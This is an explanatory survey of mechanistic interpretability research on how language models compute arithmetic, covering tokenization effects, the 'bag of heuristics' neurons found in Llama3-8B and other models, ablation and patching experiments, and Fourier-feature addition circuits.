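# Heuristic Circuits in Language Model Arithmetic and Predictions of Its Limits

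## How does a language model answer a sum?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one short piece at a time. Training adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit a large amount of text. It has no built-in calculator, but a reasonably capable model given the text "226 – 68 =" will continue it with 158. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, from the activity inside a trained network, which computation produces such an answer.

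Arithmetic is a good test case because people understand several ways of doing it, such as recalling stored answers and working column by column. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that the four language models they examined use a "bag of heuristics" rather than either of these methods. The bag consists of many neurons, each of which fires for a simple numerical pattern and makes answers that match it slightly more likely. The researchers suggested that improving models' mathematics might require training or building them differently.

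In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked newer models to multiply two four-digit numbers with no written steps. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% right, compared with 33.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2. A collection of small rules does look like a poor basis for such long, exact calculation, but Nikankin and colleagues examined different models and much smaller numbers, so both results can be true. It is harder to say whether the earlier result gave any reason to think the later one impossible, because that depends on what happens between the prompt and the answer.

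### From the prompt to 158

The model first cuts the text into tokens, the units of its vocabulary. Llama3-8B, one of the four models, splits "226 – 68 =" into four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that stands for the token from then on.

The embedding is the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. In a transformer, the network design behind these models, every token position has such a stream, and every layer reads from it and adds something back. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write one layer's work as

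$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution of the attention heads and $m$ is that of the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The stream is a running total. A layer can cancel something already there only by adding its negative.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. The model predicts the answer at the last position, the equals sign, whose embedding holds nothing about 226 or 68, so attention heads have to bring that information there. In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found three heads that matter for all four basic operations. One copies from the first number, one from the operator and one from the second number. Before this copying, the first MLP layer adds information about the numbers. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers ending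 in 8, such as 68.

The MLP layers work on each position separately and consist of neurons. Each neuron compares the stream with a fixed input pattern, its key, and adds a fixed output vector, its value, in proportion to how well the stream matches the key. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the layer's output as the sum of these scaled value vectors. One neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B is strongly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. The result of the example prompt, 158, is in this range, so the neuron adds its vector, which slightly raises the scores of 158 and nearby numbers.

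After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the equals sign by an unembedding matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and in the simplest setting the model outputs the most probable token. Since the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit of 158 is also a sum, with one term for each head and each neuron (up to a rescaling step that most analyses treat as constant). Researchers can therefore measure how much a single neuron raises or lowers the logit of a given answer.

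A forward pass is one run of the network, from input to next token. Every pass uses the same number of layers, whether the sum is 2 + 2 or something harder. To produce more than one token, the model appends each new token to the text and runs again.

### One symbol or three

Llama 3 has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so it must produce an answer such as 158 in one forward pass. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) compares it with Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write each digit as its own token. These models need three passes to write 158. They have only ten digits to choose from in each pass, but they must write the hundreds digit first, even though it can depend on a carry from the digits to its right.

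Column addition works from right to left, while a language model writes its answer from left to right. At each column $i$, counting from the right, one adds the digits and the incoming carry $c_i$ to get a total $T_i$, writes down $T_i \bmod 10$, and passes $c_{i+1} = \lfloor T_i / 10 \rfloor$ to the column on the left. For 147 + 255, the ones give 7 + 5 = 12, so one writes 2 and carries 1. The tens give 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The hundreds give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 402. A model with single-digit tokens must output the 4 first, but that digit depends on a carry that starts in the ones column and passes through the tens. The tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the ones do. In 226 – 68, the tens column has to borrow whether or not the ones do, because 2 is less than 6, so the model can get the first digit without looking at the ones.

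Three-digit tokens cause a separate problem for numbers above 999. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Adding 3529456 gives 11831536, which becomes 118, 315 and 36, so the first group of the answer covers different places from the first group of either operand. According to *IGC* (2025), which examined the same scheme in Llama 3.1, a digit's place value then depends on the length of the number, which the model cannot tell from the token alone. When Singh and Strouse (2024) added commas to the same problems in *Tokenization counts*, forcing the groups to line up from the right, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. Other separators worked about as well, but adding extra tokens alone did not help. Without the commas, accuracy was 8.25% when the answer was longer than both operands, so a model can evidently have most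 of what it needs for addition and still fail because of how the digits are grouped.

Developers split numbers into tokens in different ways. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen family use single-digit tokens, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models use tokens of up to three digits. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence that Claude Opus 4.1 groups digits in threes and that Gemini 2.5 gives each digit its own token.

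The choice also affects what researchers study. Scoring is simple when the answer is a single token. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), for example, counts a problem as correct when the most probable next token is the answer. But requiring single-token answers limits the range of numbers. GPT-J has an unbroken run of number tokens only up to 520, and the multiplication set that this paper uses for GPT-J, Llama and Pythia together comes to 3,023 pairs. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied only additions of numbers below 100. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions, since the procedures people use depend on separating a number into its digits.

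### Long multiplication

Multiplication requires more intermediate results than addition. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses the example 39 × 44. The schoolbook method adds two rows, 4 × 39 = 156 and 40 × 39 = 1560, to get 1716. Each row is the sum of two partial products, one for each digit of 39. These are 4 × 9 = 36 and 4 × 30 = 120 for the first row, and 40 × 9 = 360 and 40 × 30 = 1200 for the second.

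Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers produces $n^2$ partial products, so two four-digit numbers produce sixteen. Up to four of these fall in one column, where they can total 324 before any carry is added. When two numbers are added, a column never exceeds 19, including the carry, and the carry is never more than 1. The middle digits of a long product therefore depend on many digits of both operands, and someone who has to give the first digit first must already have done much of the work.

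### Tables, heuristics and algorithms

The terms researchers use for a model's method are easiest to distinguish by the results each method should produce. A lookup table stores answers to particular questions, so it is right for the pairs it holds and has no answer for the rest. The table grows quickly with the length of the numbers, and one covering every ordered pair of four-digit numbers would need 81 million entries. A general algorithm is one procedure that gives the right result for operands of any length. It should do as well on pairs that were not in the training data as on pairs that were, and it should also work on numbers longer than any in that data.

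A heuristic is a rule that uses part of the information to narrow down the answer without determining it. "The result ends in 8" leaves about a hundred candidates below 1,000, and "the result lies between 150 and 180" leaves about thirty. Both together leave 158, 168 and 178. Enough overlapping rules can single out one number, even for a pair absent from the model's training data, so a good score on unseen pairs does not show whether the model uses heuristics or an algorithm. Longer operands are a better test, because rules about ranges below 1,000 do not help with a twelve-digit sum unless the model learned further rules for it in training.

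*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports a clear case of the behaviour that a general algorithm predicts. In a set-up with tool use, Mamba and LSTM networks, which are recurrent alternatives to the transformer, added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly after training on step-by-step additions of at most five digits. These networks could write down their steps as they went. Testing on longer numbers is less fair when a model must answer in a single forward pass, because a column-by-column procedure needs more consecutive steps as the numbers grow, while the number of layers is fixed.

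Failure on long numbers is weaker evidence about a model's method than success. A correct procedure with a 1% chance of error in each column will get only about 37% of hundred-digit sums right. Accuracy that falls as numbers get longer is therefore as consistent with an unreliable algorithm as with a bag of heuristics. The two categories also overlap, since schoolbook multiplication relies on a memorised table of single-digit products.

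### Looking inside

Test scores don't show which method a model uses, so researchers intervene on the network. In activation patching, they replace a component's activity on one input with its activity on another and check whether the output shifts to match. Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on "21 + 17 =", stored every component's activity, then ran "226 – 68 =" and swapped in the stored activity of one component. If probability moves from 158, the correct answer, towards 38, the answer to the first prompt, that component carries information the answer depends on. Kantamneni and Tegmark worked in the opposite direction, starting with a prompt in which one operand was wrong. They inserted activity from the correct prompt and measured how far the logit of the right answer recovered.

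Ablation removes a component's contribution, either by switching it off or by fixing it at its average over many prompts. Repeated patching picks out a circuit, the subset of components that carries out the task, and ablation of everything else tests whether that subset is enough. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that survives. Nikankin and colleagues compute it as

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

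where $NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit, $c$ is the circuit, $M$ the whole model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component at its average. Their circuit for Llama3-8B scored 0.96. The figure needs some care. It is a ratio of logits and not of correct answers, and the researchers used only prompts that the model already got right. It measures how fully the circuit accounts for the model's successes, which leaves open what goes on in its failures.

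A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity from the model's activity. Baeumel and colleagues trained probes on the activity just before the first digit of a three-digit sum appears. In Mistral and Gemma, which produce one digit per token, the probes recovered the ones digit less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. In Llama 3, which produces all three digits in one token, they recovered every digit with high accuracy. This difference is expected, since only Llama 3 has to produce the ones digit at that step. However, probes show only that information is present, and an intervention such as patching is needed to show that the model uses it.

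### What "cannot multiply" can mean

How well a model does arithmetic depends on how it is allowed to answer as well as on its internal workings. In a direct answer, it gives the number without written working or a tool. This can still take several forward passes, because each pass produces one token. An eight-digit product takes eight passes if each token holds one digit and three if each holds up to three, and each pass can use the digits already written. The circuits described above cover a single pass that produces one token.

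Experimenters also have to make sure that an answer is direct, because many recent models work through intermediate steps before they reply. Baherwani and colleagues switched off the reasoning setting and, where the interface allowed it, began the model's reply with "Answer:". Bie and colleagues relied on the prompt, which asked for a sum and added "Write just the answer."

In written working, also called chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps that it can read back. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) breaks multiplication into single-digit products, small additions of a carry, and steps that pick out and join digits. Each pass then has little to do, but any of them can still go wrong. Asked for 62 × 79 in the schoolbook layout, Qwen3-8B wrote both rows correctly, 558 and 4340, but gave their sum as 4858 instead of 4898.

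Finally, a model can hand the calculation to a calculator or to code. Bie and colleagues tested models on additions of up to 100 digits. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually ran a short Python script. Its few errors came when it skipped the tool or miscopied the result.

An arithmetic ceiling is a claimed limit on the arithmetic that a model, or a kind of model, can do under stated conditions. "Models cannot multiply" can express at least three such claims, which need different evidence. One possible claim is about a single model answering directly. For example, Nikankin and colleagues found that GPT-J got 46% of multiplications right when operands went up to 300 and products fit in one token. Results from later models cannot overturn this measurement because it describes only GPT-J.

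The sentence may instead mean that transformers trained to predict text will not learn to multiply reliably. This is a forecast about models that do not exist yet, and it does not distinguish what a network could compute with suitable weights from what training will find. Bie and colleagues make that distinction for addition, which they say current architectures could do, although the trained models they tested did it unreliably. For multiplication, *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer that writes out its steps can carry out long multiplication on binary numbers, with the amount of writing growing as the square of their length. So the architecture does not, in principle, prevent a model from multiplying with written steps. The proof does not cover direct answers, where a success like GPT-5.5's counts against the forecast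 only to the extent that the newer model still uses the same architecture and training method.

The broadest version of the claim covers any system built on such models, including those that use tools. That version is false for ordinary whole numbers, because a model that can call a calculator only has to pass it the right operands and copy the result.

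## What is the bag of heuristics?

Nikankin and colleagues asked whether language models learn a procedure for arithmetic, like the column addition children are taught, or memorise sums from their training text. They found something in between, which they call a bag of heuristics. The models memorise many small rules, each covering some family of numbers.

The researchers studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without extra training in arithmetic. Every prompt had two operands from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operators and an equals sign. Division meant integer division, so the right answer to 45 ÷ 4 is 11. They dropped prompts whose answers were negative or needed more than one token. They also left worked examples out of the prompts, since examples might bring in components unrelated to calculation. Most of the detailed results are for Llama3-8B.

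### Where the calculation happens

An earlier paper, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023), patched whole layers of GPT-J on questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" Patching had the largest effect in the first MLP layer at the operands, and in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around layer 20 at the last token.

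These effects could come from information about the operands or about the result. To separate the two, Stolfo and colleagues patched between questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The same attention layers still stood out, but the effect of the MLP layers around layer 20 fell sharply. So attention seems to carry the operands to the end of the prompt, where the MLP layers turn them into a result. They found the same flow in Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA trained further on arithmetic. They did not work out how the MLP layers compute the result from the operands, which Nikankin and colleagues set out to explain.

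Both groups measured the effect of a patch in the same way. If $r$ is the right answer to the prompt and $r'$ is the answer to the prompt that supplied the new activity, the effect is

$$E(r, r') = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right] - 1$$

where $P$ is the probability before the patch and $P^*$ the probability after it. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The first ratio is 3, the second is 1.5, and the effect is 1.25. Because the measure uses ratios, a tiny probability that triples can count for more than a large one that falls by a third. This seems not to have distorted the results much, since Nikankin and colleagues found the same important components when they used logits.

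In Llama3-8B, six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, with faithfulness between 0.96 and 0.98. Multiplication needed 20 heads and reached only 0.90. All four operations share three heads, each of which copies information from one position. Performance did not change when the researchers removed any information that position had received from other positions. Each of these heads therefore passes on information about a single token, and the model first combines the two operands at the equals sign.

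The researchers then trained a linear probe for every layer and position to pick the answer out of 1,000 candidates. The probes succeeded only at the last position, starting at layer 16 of 32. The circuit has few attention heads in that half of the network, so the researchers focused on the MLP layers.

### What one neuron does

Patching neurons one at a time showed that most hardly matter. The circuit remained highly faithful when the researchers kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of the 16 later layers, about 1.5% of the total, and fixed the rest at their average values. This makes 3,200 neurons for each operation.

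On average, the sets for two different operations share 54% of their combined neurons. If the sets are the same size, about 70% of the neurons in one also appear in the other. Nikankin and colleagues considered this overlap low enough to analyse each operation as a separate circuit.

A neuron's key determines when it fires, and its value determines what it adds to the stream. This description also works for Llama 3, where the activation is the product of two comparisons with the stream. To study the key, the researchers recorded the neuron's activity for every pair of operands and plotted it as a grid. To study the value, they used the logit lens, which converts a vector inside the model directly into scores for output tokens. The scores show which numbers the neuron promotes.

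Some of the lists follow a clear pattern. For one addition neuron in layer 31, the top ten numbers are 250 to 259. A multiplication neuron in layer 30 responds to multiples of 13, and its top ten numbers, including 585, 936 and 546, are all divisible by 13. A subtraction neuron in the same layer fires when the two operands are equal, and the number it promotes most is 0.

The researchers call neurons like these direct heuristics. Their activity depends on both operands, and their values promote plausible results. Indirect heuristics depend on a single operand, and their values often contain features for later layers to use. For example, one neuron in layer 16 fires when an operand is small, but the numbers it promotes most (922, 169, 322, 258) have no obvious connection to small operands.

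Nikankin and colleagues describe the whole collection as unordered. That fits the direct heuristics, whose contributions to a logit add up, better than the indirect ones. If a neuron in layer 16 produces information that a neuron in layer 24 uses, the order of those two steps matters, and the bag has some internal structure.

### Five types of rule

The researchers looked through the grids by eye and settled on five types of heuristic.

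| Type | What the neuron responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or result within an interval | Result between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | An operand or result with a given remainder | Result divisible by 13 |
| Pattern | An operand or result whose digits fit a template | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the ones place |
| Identical operands | Two equal operands | 68 – 68 |
| Multi-result | Division problems with one of two to four unrelated results | Result 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

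The first three types have parameters, which the researchers sampled at intervals. Ranges are 10, 30, 50 or 100 wide, except in division, where they are 2, 10 or 100 wide. The divisors for the modulo type are 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15. Remainders after division by 10 or 100 are the same as final digits, so they count as patterns.

Nikankin and colleagues list as a limitation that people chose these categories, since a model may divide up numbers in ways nobody thought to look for. The sampling also makes the labels approximate. For example, a neuron that fires for operands from 105 to 205 gets the label "100 to 200".

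The other limitation they name is that all four models use multi-digit tokens. Llama 3 receives 226 as one token and must learn that it ends in 6, so rules about entire numbers may be a natural result of that format.

### How several weak rules give 158

For "226 – 68 =", Nikankin and colleagues show three of the neurons that fire. One is indirect and responds when the second operand is 5 to 25 above a multiple of 50, as 68 is. Of the other two, one promotes results between 150 and 180, and the other promotes results that end in 8. Both of those rules fit 168 and 178 as well as the correct answer, 158, so the model needs at least one more rule.

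The catalogue has several suitable rules. The table below adds two of them, a range from 130 to 160 and a pattern with 5 in the tens place, and gives each number one point for every rule it fits. This is a simplification, since real neurons contribute unequal amounts and far more than four are involved.

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | 130 to 160 | Tens digit 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
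| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

None of the rules singles out 158, but it is the only number that fits all four. It beats 155 by one point, which comes from the rule about the last digit. If the neurons that implement that rule respond weakly to this prompt, the model could easily answer 155 or another number in the 150s, even though every relevant rule is present.

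The catalogue records when neurons fire and what they promote, but it does not explain how they come to fire for the right pairs of operands. To promote results that end in 8, a neuron has to fire for 226 – 68 and 31 – 13 but not for 226 – 67. It must combine the last digits of both operands, so part of the subtraction is already done by the time it fires. A neuron that responds to differences between 150 and 180 likewise needs at least a rough estimate of the difference. Nikankin and colleagues say that some heuristics build on Fourier features, periodic codes for numbers that other researchers had found in models doing addition, and they regard those features as one part of a larger mechanism.

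### Sorting 3,200 neurons

The researchers automated the classification because a few well-chosen examples would not show that most of the circuit works this way. For example, the addition rule "the result lies between 150 and 180" fits 5,146 of the 90,601 possible prompts with operands from 0 to 300. The program ranks all prompts by how strongly they activate a neuron and takes the top 5,146. If at least 60% of these fit the rule, the neuron gets the label. For direct heuristics, the program first multiplies the activation by the score that the neuron's value gives to the right answer, so the neuron must both activate on prompts that fit the rule and promote the right answer.

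This procedure gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. The researchers could not recognise a pattern in the rest.

The 60% threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. Only about 6% of addition prompts have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron unrelated to that range would score about 6% on that rule. But half of all prompts have an even first operand, so a neuron that ignored parity would score about 50% on that rule. Since the program also tries many rules on each neuron, the 91% probably includes some weak matches.

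The figure also depends on the list of categories. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, applied the same 60% rule to the 320 neurons that mattered most for addition in Llama3-8B. They allowed only labels for a particular digit of the result, such as "ends in 6", and could label 66 neurons, or about 20%. Some drop is expected, because a neuron for results between 150 and 180 fits none of these labels. But a simple linear classifier they trained on the activity of all 320 neurons predicted each digit of the result with over 90% accuracy. The neurons evidently encode the digits as a group, although few of them track a single digit cleanly.

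### Switching the rules off

Labels describe what makes a neuron fire. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons in two ways to test whether the model relies on them as their labels suggest.

In the first experiment, the researchers took one heuristic at a time, such as "the first operand is even", and set all its neurons to zero. They then tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not, all of which it had answered correctly before. Accuracy on the matching prompts fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. The researchers say it did not fall further because some neurons don't fire for all the prompts their label covers, and because other heuristics also support the correct answer to each prompt.

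After the removal, average accuracy for addition was 56% on matching prompts and 86% on the others. For multiplication, it was 80% and 89%. The heuristics therefore have a much more specific effect in addition than in multiplication, where the attention circuit was also larger and less faithful. The evidence for the bag of heuristics is weaker for multiplication, which people cite more often than addition as something models cannot do.

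In the second experiment, the researchers used each prompt's operands and correct answer to work out which heuristics should apply, then removed the neurons that best fit those heuristics. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. The test is demanding because it uses only the arithmetic problem and the catalogue to predict which neurons the model will need.

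The same test worked in the other three models. Llama3-70B behaved most like Llama3-8B, and removing neurons affected it more than it affected Pythia or GPT-J. The researchers suggest that Llama3-70B's size and more modern training may have given it a better-developed bag of heuristics. Llama3-70B is almost nine times larger than Llama3-8B but did not show a different method, at least within this family and for these short sums.

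Du and colleagues set their 320 neurons to zero, which cut Llama3-8B's accuracy on addition from 92.0% to 0.3%. Removing 320 random neurons made no difference. They then tried to change the model's answer to a number they chose. They ranked the neurons by how much each one contributed to predicting a given digit. To turn 136, the answer to 120 + 16, into 137, they switched off the 50 neurons most important for a final 6 and set the 50 most important for a final 7 to their average activity on prompts whose answers end in 7.

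Changes of this kind succeeded 81.4% of the time for the ones digit, 68.1% for the tens digit, and only 39.0% for the hundreds digit, even with 100 neurons. Changing a final 0 to a 1 worked 98.6% of the time, but changing it to a 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. This difference would be odd if the neurons were separate switches for ten unrelated digits. Du and colleagues suggest that it may arise because the model represents neighbouring digits close together.

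These interventions are strong evidence that the neurons help produce the answer and that many have specific numerical roles. They are weaker evidence about what happens before those neurons act. A neuron that promotes results between 150 and 180 could be a rule in its own right or the last stage of a more orderly calculation, and removing it would hurt performance in either case. The failure of the probes before layer 16 is some evidence against the second possibility, but those probes tested for the complete answer, so they could have missed partial results that had not yet been combined.

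### How the bag fills during training

A model might learn one method and later replace it with another. Nikankin and colleagues looked for this in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies of the model saved at many points in training. They examined it every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to the end of training at step 143,000.

The model acquired its final heuristic neurons gradually during training. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would last to the end made up on average 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. The others mattered less and gradually fell out of use. The researchers also repeated the prompt-by-prompt removals at every checkpoint. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer always brought accuracy close to zero, while removing random heuristic neurons did much less harm.

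From this, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a competing algorithmic mechanism is unlikely at any stage they examined. The drop in accuracy to almost nothing is evidence against a hidden second method that could take over when the heuristics fail. But they examined only one model, Pythia, and only after it had become competent, so the result cannot show how it got its first sums right.

### The same sums in words and code

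All of this evidence comes from bare sums, and a model might use different neurons for a word problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared sums written as symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They identified the important neurons for each format separately and kept those that were important in all three.

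For addition and subtraction in the 8-billion-parameter model, about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough to bring faithfulness close to the full model's. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. The researchers left the attention heads and the first 16 layers untouched, so the result concerns the later MLP layers. It does not show that the model processes a word problem the same way as a sum.

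They also ran the 60% classification in each format. Nearly all of the shared neurons for addition, subtraction and multiplication received at least one label in every format, but the labels were not always the same. Only 53.9% of the addition neurons and 20.1% of the multiplication neurons had identical labels in all three formats. This measure is strict because a neuron can have several labels, and a single difference counts as a mismatch. On average, two formats agreed on about three quarters of the labels that a neuron received in either. The neurons carry over between formats better than their labels do, which is another reason to treat the labels as approximate.

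### Why the model gets some sums wrong

The models get some sums in this small range wrong, whereas a general algorithm carried out without mistakes would get them all right. Nikankin and colleagues considered two ways a bag of heuristics could fail. Too few rules might apply to a given prompt, or enough rules might apply but their neurons might fire too weakly or give too little weight to the right answer.

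The researchers compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B had answered correctly with 50 that it had answered incorrectly. The prompts it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. The researchers then added up how much all the heuristic neurons raised the logit of the right answer, and this total was slightly higher for the prompts the model got right. They conclude that the main problem is weak support for the right answer rather than a shortage of rules.

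The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. The difference and the sample were both small, and the comparison covers only the support for the right answer. Even when that support is strong, the model will answer incorrectly if a wrong answer has more. In the example above, the result would depend on how strongly the rules favoured 155 as well as 158.

Du and colleagues later used their steering method on additions where Llama3-8B had got the ones digit wrong. By adjusting the top 50 neurons, they corrected 213 of 388 errors. They had to know the right digit to do this, so the method isn't a practical way to improve the model's arithmetic, but the result shows that the neurons needed for the right answer were often available.

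Naganna and colleagues looked for arithmetic problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer repaired over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction when the failed run was in symbols and the successful run was in code or words. For multiplication, it repaired 80% to 85%. Copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none.

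Naganna and colleagues take this to mean that the model has one set of arithmetic neurons, which are sometimes in the wrong state. That seems right but incomplete. The copied activity came from a run in which the model had already found the answer, and the answer forms in the later MLP layers, so the transfer may have delivered a finished result. If so, it shows where the failure becomes visible but not where it began. The cause could be earlier, in how the model read the operands or combined them at the last position.

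## How do Fourier features add numbers?

Heuristic neurons that respond to the last digit of a result need an input that already combines the last digits of both operands. Researchers first learned how a network can compute such an input by training models far smaller than any language model on addition that wraps around. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, because only the remainder after division by 12 counts.

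In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. By then the network represented each number as an angle and added numbers by adding their angles.

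### Adding angles

A period $T$ turns a number into an angle, with each unit counting for 360/$T$ degrees. With a period of 10, each unit is 36°. Ten units make a full turn, so the angle depends only on the last digit. For 36 + 59, the first angle is 36 × 36° = 1296°, which is 216° after removing full turns. The second is 59 × 36° = 2124°, or 324°. They add up to 540°, or 180°. Since 180 ÷ 36 = 5, the sum ends in 5, as 95 does.

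A network can store such an angle as a point on a circle, using the two coordinates $\cos(2\pi n/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/T)$. This pair is the Fourier feature of the number $n$ with period $T$. Adding the coordinates of two points does not add their angles. For that, the network has to multiply coordinates, following the angle-addition identities:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

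The coordinates are (–0.809, –0.588) for 36 and (0.809, –0.588) for 59. The identities give a cosine of –0.655 – 0.345 = –1 and a sine of –0.476 + 0.476 = 0. These are the coordinates of the point at 180°.

The network then scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(2\pi(a+b-c)/T)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ has the same angle as the sum. With a period of 10 and a sum ending in 5, the answers 5, 95 and 195 all score 1, and 96 scores 0.81.

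Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles. Adding 1 to a number moves it around them by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps respectively, where each step is 360/113 degrees. Because 113 is prime, every circle has a separate place for each of the 113 numbers, so one circle would be enough if the network were perfectly precise. But on the 14-step circle, an answer that is too large by 8 lands only 3.2° from the right one and scores 0.998 instead of 1. The other circles help separate the two answers. If all five have equal weight, the right answer's scores add up to 5 and the wrong one's to about 1.4.

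The researchers tested this account by removing waves from the network's output. Removing any of the five key frequencies made its predictions clearly worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss, a measure of error, by 70%. They also tracked the circuit during training and found that it formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, when accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. Accuracy rose only as the network shed its memorised answers, so for most of that time a test score would not have revealed that a general method was forming.

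Other networks learn the same task differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the method above the Clock and found a rival, the Pizza, in networks trained on addition modulo 59. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points and works out which slice of the disc it falls in. This avoids multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's, so a network can do it without attention. With $w = 2\pi k/59$, where $k$ sets the spacing on the circle, the score of an answer becomes

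$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is zero when the two points are opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The network compensates by using more circles. Its accuracy was 32.8% when the researchers kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three.

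Zhong and colleagues could shift a network from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm by giving attention a larger role. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for representing numbers as points on a circle. Yet both networks that passed and networks that failed reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums.

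### Size and remainder in GPT-2-XL

The last digit of a sum wraps around to 0 after 9, even though the sum itself does not. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for periodic features in GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on additions of numbers up to 260, and it then got 99.74% of held-out problems right.

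Their main example was "Put together 15 and 93", whose answer is 108. They applied the logit lens to the output of each layer. Some layers promoted all numbers near 108. Others promoted numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a given number. For example, the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's provisional answers were rarely exact but often within 10 of the right one.

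A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves of different periods. Applied to these scores, it showed strong short waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and long waves with periods up to 520. The short waves determine the answer's remainders, and the long ones give its approximate size. A long wave has a broad peak, so its exact position is hard to determine. When the researchers kept only the wave with period 520, the answers clustered around the right number but were exactly right less than 4% of the time. When they kept only the wave with period 2, the model correctly gave an odd or even answer 99.59% of the time.

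For 36 + 59, a rough estimate of 93 and a last digit of 5 are enough to give 95, because 95 is the closest number to 93 that ends in 5. This works as long as the estimate is within 4 of the correct sum. The model never has to carry a 1 from the ones to the tens, because the estimate is already based on both whole operands.

Zhou and colleagues then filtered waves out of the attention and MLP layers. They counted periods of about 10 or less as short.

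| Layers filtered | Accuracy without long periods | Accuracy without short periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLP | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

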